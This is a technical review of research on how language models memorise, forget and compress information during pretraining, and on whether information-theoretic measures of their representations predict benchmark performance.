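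The study describes the decline through R(t), the share of the gain that remains t steps after its peak. For two later times t₁ and t₂,

$$R(t_2) - R(t_1) \approx -a \log\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

The model therefore loses as much of its gain between 10 and 100 steps as it does between 100 and 1,000. At the checkpoint after 500 billion tokens, the decay constant a was 0.25 for the exact wording of passages seen as identical copies and 0.21 for passages seen in paraphrase. Identical copies produced a bigger gain at first, but by the end the two kinds of passage had improved about equally. Forgetting was also faster with smaller batches. The falling learning rate made forgetting appear to slow down late in pretraining, an effect that vanished when the researchers held the rate constant.

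The researchers call this relationship a power law, but their formula describes a logarithmic decline, which, unlike a power law, reaches zero after a finite time. They hypothesize a "learnability threshold", an interval between mentions beyond which a model forgets a fact completely before seeing it again and so never learns it, however long training lasts. This hypothesis depends on the decline reaching zero, but they tracked forgetting for only 1,500 steps after the last insertion, or about 6 billion tokens. If the decline levels off after that, as it did in Tirumala and colleagues' curves, models could still slowly learn rare facts.

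Evidence on whether models get better at retaining new material as pretraining proceeds is mixed. *Retentive or Forgetful?* (2023) reports that longer pretraining lets models memorise repeated facts faster and better. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more research on training dynamics, cites evidence that models absorb exact sequences most readily 10 to 20 percent of the way through training, even though they have more unused capacity before that. It suggests that models very early in training may lack the linguistic structure needed to encode a sequence. However, it also cites evidence that later checkpoints memorise more readily.

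The best-controlled results so far come from *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025). They trained pairs of models with 1 or 8 billion weights on 100 or 500 billion tokens. The training data was nearly the same within each pair, except that one model's data also included book passages, biographies and test questions, each inserted up to 256 times. Models memorised a text less well when the same number of copies appeared in a larger dataset. Wei and colleagues also trained six 1-billion-weight models with the texts inserted during different phases of pretraining. These models could forget texts that did not recur, so the team recommends placing sensitive data early in training.

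### Why repeated texts fade and some rare ones last

Models can retain some texts that appeared only a few times in the training data. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, using Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion weights. For each model, they chose 32 sequences from each of four classes. The finished model could recite the sequences in two of the classes from a 32-token prompt. One of these classes contained sequences with more than five copies in the training data, and the other contained sequences with five or fewer. The remaining two classes were controls, split by number of copies in the same way, with sequences the model could not recite.

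Their method divides each change in the loss on a text x among its causes. A training step subtracts an update from the weights, and the update is a sum of parts: one for each text in the batch, one for weight decay, and one for the momentum left over from earlier steps. The contribution of a part u to the loss on x is

$$\mathcal{I}(x) = -\,\Phi(x)\cdot u = -\,\lVert\Phi(x)\rVert\;\lVert u\rVert\;\cos(\Phi(x),u)$$

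Here Φ(x) is the gradient of the loss on x, averaged along the path from the old weights to the new ones. This averaging makes the contributions add up exactly to the change in loss. The three factors on the right are the sensitivity of the loss on x to changes in the weights, the size of the update, and the alignment between them. Positive alignment lowers the loss on x and negative alignment raises it.

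Suppose a model has only two weights and Φ(x) = (1, 0). If x contributes the update (0.3, 0.4), its alignment with Φ(x) is 0.6 and the loss on x falls by 0.3. If another text contributes (−0.1, 0.2), the loss on x rises by 0.1, and the model has forgotten a little of x. A third text that contributes (0, 0.5) changes the weights as much as x did but doesn't change the loss on x, because its update is at right angles to Φ(x).

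The public Pythia checkpoints don't include optimiser state, so Eichin and colleagues left out the momentum term and estimated the update scaling from 256 other training sequences. They simulated one training step at each checkpoint, with the chosen sequences added to a batch of ordinary text, rather than finding the steps at which the model was actually trained on those sequences.

In the 1-billion-weight model, each text's alignment with its own update averaged 0.3 to 0.4 for the frequently repeated memorised sequences through most of training, compared with about 0.25 for the rare memorised sequences and 0.18 for the controls. An exposure to a memorised text therefore moves the weights in an especially useful direction.

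From step 256 onwards, other training data instead raised the loss on the repeated sequences, and this effect strengthened until the end of training. Weight decay also raised the loss. Most of the damage occurred in the lowest layers, where the model's memory of these texts was also most sensitive to change. For the rare memorised sequences, alignment with other data stayed near zero. Eichin and colleagues conclude that ordinary training keeps overwriting repeated texts, which survive because new copies restore them. Rare memorised texts last because other updates are nearly at right angles to them, like the third update in the two-weight example.

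Some of this pattern follows from how the sequences were chosen. If a text recurs often and its loss has stopped changing, the improvement from training on its copies must be offsetting damage from something else. If a text has few copies and the model can still recite it at the end of training, other data cannot have damaged it much. The decomposition confirms both and locates the damage in particular layers, but it doesn't explain why some rare texts are not overwritten. The memorised classes also exclude texts that the model learned early and later forgot.

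Much of the memorisation appeared early. By step 10,000 of 143,000, the 1-billion-weight model could predict more than 80 percent of the tokens in the memorised sequences, almost twice the share in the controls. It learned basic grammar over the same period, and its score on a grammar test reached a first plateau at about that step. The loss on repeated sequences had diverged from the loss on the controls by step 256, and the loss on rare ones by step 1,000.

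Memorisation can hardly explain such an early gap between the rare sequences and the controls, because a sequence with at most five copies spread over the training data has about a 5 percent chance or less of appearing in the first 1,000 steps. Most of the rare sequences must have been easier to predict than the controls before the model saw them, perhaps because they resemble other texts. This predictability may be one reason a model can memorise a text from so few exposures.

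Eichin and colleagues also tested whether they could predict early in training which texts the model would memorise. At step 10,000, the loss alone separated memorised sequences from controls with 84.4 percent accuracy. Adding the measures from the decomposition raised this to 90.6 percent, a difference of 8 sequences out of 128. The gain was larger for the 6.9-billion-weight model, from 77.3 to 88.3 percent.

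Eichin and colleagues found that other data and weight decay did less damage in larger models, which fits Tirumala and colleagues' finding that larger models forget less. But they did not replicate the finding that larger models also memorise faster. Across the Pythia models, the loss on memorised sequences flattened at about the same point, around step 5,000. The two studies measured speed differently. Tirumala and colleagues counted how many exposures or updates a model needed before its top prediction was correct for a given share of training tokens, so better general prediction also counted as faster memorisation. Eichin and colleagues chose a small set of sequences for each model that it could recite by the end of training, and followed those. Neither study inserted the same unfamiliar texts at the same steps into the training of models of different sizes and subtracted what each model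 could predict without them.

### Forgotten texts that return

A text that a model has stopped reciting can become recoverable later. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on Wikipedia passages. They had added email addresses from a public archive of the energy company Enron to these passages, using each address exactly once. They saved ten checkpoints per run, prompted each one with 25,000 short excerpts from unrelated web pages, and searched the output for the addresses.

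The model forgot addresses throughout training, and some reappeared at later checkpoints after it trained on text that shared word sequences with them, such as a name. Other addresses could not be recovered at the first checkpoint after the model saw them but could be recovered later, which Borkar and colleagues call assisted memorisation. In their experiments, these made up as much as a third of the memorised addresses.

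Borkar and colleagues ran two tests to find out why some addresses become recoverable only later in training. In the first, they took four addresses and repeated the training between exposure and later recovery seven times each, using different text. The address became recoverable in only about 36 percent of these runs, so further training did not always make an address recoverable. In the second, they removed later passages containing names that overlapped with such addresses and trained again, after which 167 of 177 addresses were no longer recoverable.

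Overlapping text might also help a model guess an email address, since many combine a first name, last name and domain. Researchers could measure how often this happens by training a copy of the model on the same later text without ever showing it the address. The results come from fine-tuning, with small batches and much less data than pretraining, so they don't indicate how often forgotten texts return over trillions of tokens.

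Several other results show that failed recall does not prove the weights have lost a text. Morris and colleagues trained models that could not complete any of their training sequences, yet the loss alone was enough to identify which sequences had been in the training data, with a score of 0.97 out of 1. The weights held some information about those texts, but not enough to reproduce them. According to Borkar and colleagues, a 2024 study recovered hidden memories by adding random noise.

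Recall can even change while the weights stay the same. Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce 10 to 20 percent of the recitations an earlier study had recorded for the same Pythia models, probably because of small numerical differences between computers. In their 1-billion-weight model, switching off a single attention head in the first layer left only 6 memorised sequences recoverable. That head probably helped the model retrieve the other sequences, since one head is unlikely to have stored them all. Most of the stored information was probably still in the weights.

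Some information is lost because the weights don't have the capacity for all of it. A model may still hold traces of a text that it can't reproduce when prompted, so a stronger test of forgetting compares it with a model that never saw the text. If both models give the text the same probability and take equally long to learn it, there is little reason to think that any trace remains. The paired models of Wei and colleagues allow this comparison. For the average text in a large dataset, the trace is probably tiny. Morris and colleagues estimate that with 100 or more training tokens per weight, it is no longer possible to tell from the loss whether an average text was in the training data. OLMo 2 7B was trained on about 560 tokens per weight.

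### From information in the weights to information in the activations

Theory suggests that example forgetting and input forgetting are connected. In *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, Achille and Soatto (2018) argue that limiting the information in a network's weights also limits the information in its activations.

One argument models each weight as a trained value multiplied by random noise. The more noise there is, the fewer bits the weight carries about the training data. The noise also blurs the layer's output, so inputs with similar outputs become hard to distinguish. Later layers cannot recover information lost in an earlier one, by the data-processing inequality. If the training objective penalizes information in the weights, the weights will become noisier and the network's representations will hold less information about the input.

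A single output shows the size of the effect. Suppose that it is a weighted sum of many unrelated inputs with the same variance, and that the noise changes each weight by a random percentage with variance α. The noise in the output then has about α times the variance of the signal, so the output carries roughly

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\right)$$

bits about the input. With α = 0.01, or errors of about 10 percent in each weight, this is 3.3 bits. With α = 1, it is 0.5 bits. The same change removes about 3.3 bits of precision from each weight.

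The result assumes that the noise multiplies the weights and is independent from one weight to the next. It also assumes that the outputs approximately follow a bell curve, which is reasonable when each output sums many inputs. The version that most closely links the information in the weights to the information in the activations applies to a single layer whose inputs are uncorrelated and rarely extreme. For a deep network, Achille and Soatto have only an upper limit on the information in the activations, so a network could have a great deal of information in its weights and very little in its last layer.

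The upper limit is also unlikely to matter for a large language model. Suppose the noise leaves each weight about 3.6 bits of precision, to match Morris and colleagues' capacity estimate. Each output then carries about 3.6 bits by the formula, and a representation of 4,096 numbers can carry up to about 14,700 bits, enough to identify more than 850 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. Conklin and colleagues estimate one-token complexity at around 1 bit. This comparison mixes different definitions of information and ignores attention, but the limit is so far above the estimates that limited weight capacity cannot by itself explain why measured complexity falls.

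Achille and Soatto's argument also assumes noise in the weights, which a finished language model doesn't have. Rounding the weights limits the information in them as strictly as noise does, but it doesn't blur the outputs in the same way. Nikolaou and colleagues could recover prompts even from models with four-bit weights. The argument therefore supports a link between the weights and what a decoder of limited precision can extract, but it doesn't show that the exact vectors lose information.

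Nobody appears to have measured both the information in a language model's weights and the information in its representations. Morris and colleagues measured only the first, and Conklin and colleagues only the second. Kawaguchi and colleagues' limit on generalisation contains a term for each, but they did not test it on large language models. *Hubble* would be a good place to start, because its checkpoints are public and the number of copies of each inserted text is known.

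The existing studies have only the Pythia models in common. Eichin and colleagues found that ordinary training overwrites memorised texts less in the larger models. On Conklin and colleagues' information plane, the 1.4-billion-weight Pythia compresses, while the 6.9-billion-weight version is still expanding late in training. So the larger model both forgets less of its training text and compresses its input less. This would be expected if forgetting and compression were linked, but it compares only two models, and the larger one could differ in both respects because it has more weights for the same amount of data.

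## What is kept, and whether it predicts ability

Complexity is a single total, so a model that represents the current word in detail can have the same complexity as one that represents more of the preceding passage. Conklin and colleagues therefore broke the total down by position in the text. They also compared their measures with models' scores on standard tests to see whether better-compressed models are more capable.

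### Information about the current token and its context

The division uses the chain rule for mutual information. If xₜ is the current token and xₜ₋₁ the one before it, then

$$I(Z; x_t, x_{t-1}) = I(Z; x_t) + I(Z; x_{t-1} \mid x_t)$$

The last term measures the information the representation carries about the previous token beyond what the current token already implies. This avoids counting the same information twice. If "Angeles" always follows "Los" in a sample, encoding "Los" in the representation of "Angeles" adds nothing to this term, because "Angeles" already implies it.

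In this invented example, the representations have a total entropy of 0.90:

| Tokens in the label | Complexity | Added by the earliest token | Share of total entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 20% |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.09 | 10% |
| Unexplained | – | 0.36 | 40% |

In the OLMo 2 models, the last four tokens account for most of the total. Conklin and colleagues think this is because words that help to predict one another tend to be close together in language. They liken a language model to an n-gram model (an older kind of program that predicts from counts of short phrases) with a far longer window and enough smoothing to learn from finite data.

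Rare labels probably inflate this majority. If every four-token label were unique, only the entropy of a single representation, about 0.4, would remain unexplained. The four tokens would appear to explain 0.50 of the total 0.90, or 56 percent, regardless of what the model had learned.

This problem affects the comparison between model sizes less, because the three OLMo 2 models process the same text with the same tokenizer. The 1-billion-weight model devotes a larger share to the current token and a smaller share to its context than the 7- and 32-billion-weight models. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but the result makes sense, since a larger network has more capacity to learn how a word's meaning depends on its context.

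### Correlations with test scores

Conklin and colleagues then took 47 open models from six families and compared each measure with the models' average scores on six benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has more than 12,000 questions in 14 subjects, with ten options each. GPQA has 448 graduate-level science questions, and skilled non-experts with web access answer only about 34 percent of them correctly. MATH Level 5 contains competition problems, BIG-Bench Hard has 23 varied reasoning tasks, and MuSR asks questions about stories such as murder mysteries. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

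The results are rank correlations, which compare the order of the models on two measures and range from −1 to 1. The last two columns of the table give them in more familiar terms, and the final column assumes both measures roughly follow a bell curve.

| Measure | Rank correlation | p-value | Variation in ranks explained | How often the model with the higher value would score better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
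| Complexity | −0.38 | 0.006 | 14% | 37% |
| Expressivity | 0.08 | 0.575 | 1% | 53% |
| Optimality ratio | 0.52 | below 0.001 | 27% | 68% |
| Preference information | 0.76 | 0.001 or below | 58% | 78% |

Complexity, expressivity and the ratio are measured using one-token labels on C4, a sample of web text, without any benchmark data. Even so, a measure computed in one pass over ordinary web pages is related to performance on competition mathematics, which is the strongest evidence that the information plane reflects more than artifacts of the estimator.

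Across the same 47 models, better scores go with a smaller share for the current token and larger shares for the second, third and fourth tokens back. This suggests that the negative correlation for complexity reflects a shift in which tokens the models keep information about, rather than better models forgetting more of their input. Suppose one model has a one-token complexity of 0.15 and a four-token complexity of 0.45, while another has 0.09 and 0.54. The second model has the lower complexity as the table measures it, but it holds more information about the passage.

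Conklin and colleagues describe the better models as devoting less of their representations to distinctions between tokens and more to context. This changes what information the representations hold about the input. The models would be forgetting input only if the total amount of that information also fell, and a correlation with one-token complexity can't establish that.

The optimality ratio correlates with performance at every label length, but it is harder to interpret with longer labels because rare labels push it towards 1.

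### How far the correlations can be trusted

A correlation of 0.52 leaves nearly three-quarters of the variation in ranks unexplained. The estimate is also uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval that would run from about 0.27 to 0.70 if the 47 models were independent. They are not, because models in one family share much of their design, training text and tokenizer. If the 47 models provided only as much information as 20 independent ones, the interval would widen to between 0.10 and 0.78. If they provided only as much as 12, it would run from −0.08 to 0.84 and include zero.

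A few successful families could therefore produce much of the pattern. A developer with unusually good training text might release ten models that score well and also happen to have high ratios. Calculating the correlation within each family, or leaving out one family at a time, would show how much of the pattern depends on a few families.

Model size is another possible cause. Larger models generally score better on these benchmarks, and if they also have higher ratios, the two will correlate even if compression contributes nothing. A partial correlation adjusts for this. For a measure x, test scores y and size s, it is

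$$r_{xy\cdot s} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xs}\,r_{ys}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xs}^2)(1-r_{ys}^2)}}$$

If model size had a correlation of 0.6 with both the ratio and the scores, controlling for size would reduce the 0.52 correlation to 0.25. Conklin and colleagues calculated partial correlations that hold the number of weights constant, but in their text they interpret only the unadjusted correlations. Even a strong partial correlation would not account for the amount and quality of the training text, which could improve both the representations and the test scores.

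The study also reports more than 20 correlations with performance, counting the four measures, the shares for each token position, the ratios at longer label lengths and the separate results for each benchmark. One standard correction for multiple comparisons divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives about 0.002. The correlations for the ratio and preference information still meet this threshold, but the one for complexity, with a p-value of 0.006, does not. The correction is strict because many of the tests overlap, but the result for complexity still looks fragile.

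None of these adjustments would show that a correlation is causal. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory* (2021) similarly argued that it was unclear whether mutual information in the small networks of the original dispute had any causal connection with generalisation.

### Preference information

The measure with the highest correlation asks a different question about the representations. The Tulu dataset contains prompts with two responses each, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. Conklin and colleagues use this mark as the label in the same formula as before:

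$$I(Z;\text{preference}) = \mathcal{H}(Z) - \tfrac{1}{2}\mathcal{H}(Z\mid\text{preferred}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\mathcal{H}(Z\mid\text{rejected})$$

The halves assume that the two groups have equal numbers of tokens. The result is zero if preferred and rejected text produce the same average pattern over the 100 reference directions. Because the label has only two values, the result is at most 1 bit, or 0.15 on the normalised scale.

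The averages cover thousands of unrelated prompts, so a difference between good and bad responses shows up in them only if it shifts the representations in a consistent direction. A general difference in tone or layout could easily do this, as could a difference in length, which gives one group more tokens late in the text. A wrong digit in an otherwise identical calculation would barely change the averages unless the model represented many kinds of errors in a similar way.

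Conklin and colleagues point out that Tulu's preferences also reward correct and relevant answers. The measure therefore partly tests whether a model can tell right answers from wrong ones, as most of the benchmarks do. This overlap makes the correlation of 0.76 less surprising than the correlation of 0.52 for the ratio on web text. Testing models on pairs of equally correct responses that differ only in style would separate knowledge of preferences from knowledge of the subject.

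The optimality ratio is related to performance in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge, but its correlation with IFEval, the instruction-following benchmark, is only 0.07 (p = 0.631). Preference information correlates more strongly with IFEval, at 0.39 (p = 0.004), though this p-value would also fail the strict correction. Conklin and colleagues infer that compression during pretraining supports general knowledge and reasoning, while the ability to follow a format or word count comes from post-training.

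In a comparison of two model families before and after post-training, Llama models consistently gained preference information. Among the Gemma models, only the Gemma 3 generation gained it consistently, and earlier generations showed no significant pattern. Complexity hardly changed.

The small change in complexity doesn't fit easily with the prediction in Conklin's essay that post-training will push out information useful only for continuing raw text. Losing a lot of that information should lower complexity, unless the model gained a similar amount of other information. The paper's own description, that post-training edits what pretraining has compressed, matches the measurements better. Li and colleagues' results complicate this, since different kinds of post-training moved effective rank in opposite directions.

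### Possible uses during training

If the ratio tracks ability, developers could use it during training. Conklin and colleagues suggest, but have not yet tested, ending pretraining when the model stops getting closer to the bound, or choosing the checkpoint with the highest ratio or the most preference information. Either would take far less compute than running a full set of benchmarks on every checkpoint.

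The correlations come from finished models, and a pattern across models may not hold within a single training run. Taller adults tend to weigh more, but an adult who gains weight does not grow taller. A stopping rule would need evidence from successive checkpoints of the same model, with test scores for each.

A simple rule could also stop a run at the wrong time. If it acted on the first pause, it might end training before compression began. It would also have cut short the run of the 1-billion-weight OLMo 2, which drifts away from the bound. Nobody has checked whether stopping early would have made that model worse.

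The ratio would also have to be a better guide to choosing checkpoints than the loss on new text, which developers already monitor. A fair trial would fix the rule in advance, apply it to several runs, and compare the chosen checkpoints against those with the lowest loss. If the two sets were equally capable, measuring information would not improve the choice.

### Changing compression during training

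Training models to compress more and seeing whether they improve would give stronger evidence that compression helps. Yu (2025) reports such an experiment in a workshop paper, *Memorization-Compression Cycles Improve Generalization*. The paper defines the goal of language modelling as predicting as well as possible and, among equally good solutions, finding the one whose representations have the lowest entropy.

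During ordinary pretraining, Yu compared the gradient of the prediction loss with the gradient of matrix-based entropy, which in its simplest form is the logarithm of effective rank. If the two gradients point in similar directions, a step that improves prediction also compresses the representations. If they point in opposing directions, better prediction requires more varied representations. The alignment alternated between positive and negative, which Yu describes as a cycle of memorisation and compression. The information plane of the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 instead shows one period of expansion followed by one long period of compression. Both patterns could occur in the same run, since short reversals would not show up in a plot of widely spaced checkpoints.

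The proposed training method, Gated Phase Transition (GAPT), deliberately alternates between a phase focused on prediction and a phase that also compresses the representations. The switch times are not fixed in advance but depend on how training is going. On web text, a GPT-2 model trained with GAPT had 50 percent lower matrix-based entropy and 4.8 percent lower prediction loss.

That 4.8 percent improvement would lower a loss of 4.7 bits per token by 0.23 bits, raising the typical probability of the correct token by about 17 percent. Yu also reports 35 percent better generalisation to unfamiliar cases in a multiplication task. In a simulation of catastrophic forgetting, GAPT kept the representations of different material further apart.

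These results favour the idea that compression can help, because predictions improved when the training method changed, but they don't yet isolate compression as the cause. GAPT adds both an entropy penalty and a switching schedule, and either could help a small model learn faster. A more informative comparison would train one model with the same switching schedule but an unrelated penalty, and another with the same entropy penalty but no switching. Both models would need equal computation, equally careful tuning and several random starts.

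The experiment also changed a different quantity from the one Conklin and colleagues measure. Halving matrix-based entropy could mean going from an effective rank of 100 to one of 10, but a fall in effective rank doesn't show that a model has lost irrelevant detail about its input. To connect the two lines of research, someone would have to measure complexity and expressivity in models trained with and without GAPT. This would take little compute with models as small as GPT-2, although a gain at that size may not carry over to models with billions of weights.

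### Comparison with human categories

People compress too, as when they use the word "bird" for thousands of species and leave out most of the differences between them. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) asked whether language models group things in the same way.

Shani and colleagues took their human data from three classic psychology studies, published between 1973 and 1978, in which people judged how well items represented a category. An orange, for example, is a more typical fruit than a squash. Together the studies cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. The researchers extracted a vector for each item from more than 40 models, then used k-means clustering to sort each model's vectors into as many groups as there were human categories.

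The clusters matched the human categories better than chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the best layer of a typical model scored about 0.55, according to the main text. BERT-large, a 2018 model with 340 million weights, reached 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times its size. BERT is an encoder, so it also reads the words after a position, which decoders such as OLMo 2 do not.

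The size of the agreement is uncertain, at least for the models' input vectors, which represent words without context. The main text gives an average of about 0.45 for these vectors, but a table in the appendix lists no value above 0.29 for any model and dataset, and values close to zero for many decoders. Encoders rank above decoders in both places, so that ranking is probably more reliable than the absolute figures.

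Agreement was much weaker within categories. Shani and colleagues tested whether models' vectors reflect typicality, such as a robin being a more typical bird than a penguin. They compared each item's vector with the vector for its category name, then correlated the similarities with human ratings. The correlation reached 0.38 for BERT-large on one dataset but stayed below 0.15 for most decoders' input vectors. The layers that separated the categories best generally reflected typicality even less.

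They interpret this as a loss of nuance through compression. But the correlation could also be low because cosine similarity is a crude way to read a vector. A model might represent typicality along a few directions that barely affect the cosine, and use them when asked which animal is the more typical bird. Training a probe to predict the human ratings would show whether the information is missing or cosine similarity fails to detect it.

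Shani and colleagues also scored the groupings with a formula based on rate-distortion theory:

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta\,\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c}\sum_{i\in c}\lVert e_i - \bar e_c\rVert^2$$

Here X is the item, C is its group, eᵢ is the item's vector and ē꜀ is the average vector of its group. The first term counts the bits that the group reveals about the item. The second measures how spread out each group's vectors are. A lower total is better, and the researchers set β to 1. For every number of clusters they tried, the models' clusters had lower totals than the human categories. The researchers conclude that models compress more efficiently, while people keep apparently inefficient categories that support flexible reasoning.

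The comparison favours the models. Human categories have no vectors of their own, so their spread also has to be measured with a model's vectors, and k-means chooses groups to reduce the spread of those vectors. Suppose a model places four foods on a line, with orange at 0, carrot at 1, pear at 5 and leek at 6. K-means groups orange with carrot and pear with leek, for a total of 1.25. The human categories of fruit and vegetable also make two groups of two, but their total is 7.25. If another model placed the two fruits together and the two vegetables together, the human grouping would have the lower total of the two. The models' lower totals therefore mainly show that human categories differ from those that best fit the models' vectors.

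People look more efficient when their compression is measured against what they need it for. *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, a 2018 study co-written by Tishby and cited by Shani and colleagues, applied the information bottleneck to colour words. It measured how well these words help a listener work out which colour the speaker means, and found that the naming systems of many languages come close to the theoretical limit.

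When Conklin and colleagues call a language model's compression optimal, they mean optimal for predicting nearby tokens. A representation optimal for that purpose could still be poor for judging typicality or reasoning about causes.

Shani and colleagues also tested whether their score predicts ability. In 13 instruction-tuned models, its correlation with results on the MMLU exam questions was −0.20 (p = 0.508), which they take as evidence that compression and benchmark performance are separate. But with so few models, the confidence interval runs from about −0.68 to 0.39. Lower scores mean better compression, so the interval includes both no relationship and one as strong as Conklin and colleagues report.

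They also compared 57 checkpoints of an earlier 7-billion-weight OLMo. Agreement with human categories rose quickly over the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps, then slowly. During the slow stage, the layer with the best agreement moved from the 29th to the 23rd. The model thus kept the broad categories but changed where it represented them.

### General rules and stored examples

A model can recognise a category by learning what its members have in common or by remembering particular members. Psychologists have long debated which method people use. A model that has compressed its training data should depend more on general patterns, but total compression doesn't show how much it relies on each method.

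*Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) separates generalization from memorization in an artificial language whose rules are fully known. The vocabulary has 60 tokens, and every string is six tokens long. A model that gives every possible string equal probability needs 6 log₂ 60, or 35.44 bits, per string. The grammar allows two million strings, so a model that gives equal probability to those strings and none to the rest needs 20.93 bits. Learning the rules can therefore save at most 14.51 bits per string on average.

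Any further reduction in the bits needed for a training string has to come from memory of that string. If a trained model encodes the string in 18 bits, the grammar accounts for 14.51 of the 17.44 bits saved, and the other 2.93 are specific to the example. The researchers check this with strings kept out of training, whose encoded length should approach 20.93 bits as the model learns the rules. Tracking both kinds of string over training shows whether the model learns examples first and then rules, or both together.

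Morris and colleagues measure memorisation in a similar way, with a reference model in place of the known grammar. Natural language has no exact equivalent of the 20.93 bits, so any division between general knowledge and memory depends on the reference model. Both methods use the model's output probabilities, so they can detect example forgetting but not how the representations changed.

### The whole model and its individual features

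Most research on interpreting language models studies specific parts or properties of a model. Some researchers train probes to detect a property such as part of speech. Others trace circuits, groups of components that carry out a particular computation, or use sparse autoencoders to break representations into features that people may be able to recognise. In his essay, Conklin objects that large distributed systems are hard to understand from their parts alone. The paper proposes measuring the whole model instead.

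A whole-model measure needs no training and applies the same procedure to every model, so it can rank dozens of models or follow one through hundreds of checkpoints. It also accepts any label that researchers can attach to the text. Besides tokens and preferences, Conklin and colleagues mention the language of a passage as a possible label. In this respect the measure resembles a probe with a fixed, limited decoder. Like a probe, it can't show that the model uses the information the measure finds.

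The averages can also miss important features. If a feature marks the 1 percent of tokens that belong to medical advice, even a perfect record of it adds only about 0.08 bits per token, or 0.012 on the normalised scale. A model could lose this feature entirely while its complexity changed by less than it ordinarily varies between checkpoints. To find out whether a model recognises medical questions, a researcher would have to label the relevant text first, because the total doesn't show this.

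Researchers can use methods that isolate features to answer such a question and then test the answer. For example, Ge and colleagues removed a few dozen features and disrupted the model's handling of subject-verb agreement, which is evidence that the model relied on them. Measuring complexity can't provide that kind of evidence, because it doesn't change the model. However, researchers never know whether a list of features is complete. A crosscoder finds only the features its training allows, and those it misses may contain as much information as those it recovers, so it can't give the total that Conklin and colleagues estimate.

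Tracking a single structure during training can reveal events that the general trend hides. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) tracked syntactic attention structure, meaning attention heads that specialise in grammatical relations such as the link between a verb and its object. It studied masked language models, which learn by filling in missing words. The models generally tended towards compression throughout training, but went through a distinct period of memorisation while acquiring this structure.

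The two approaches would be more useful together. Researchers could remove a known feature and measure how far complexity and expressivity fall. If complexity fell but expressivity and the model's predictions stayed the same, the feature would be a concrete example of surplus information. Repeating the test at earlier checkpoints would show whether training discards such features, which researchers cannot determine from the totals alone.
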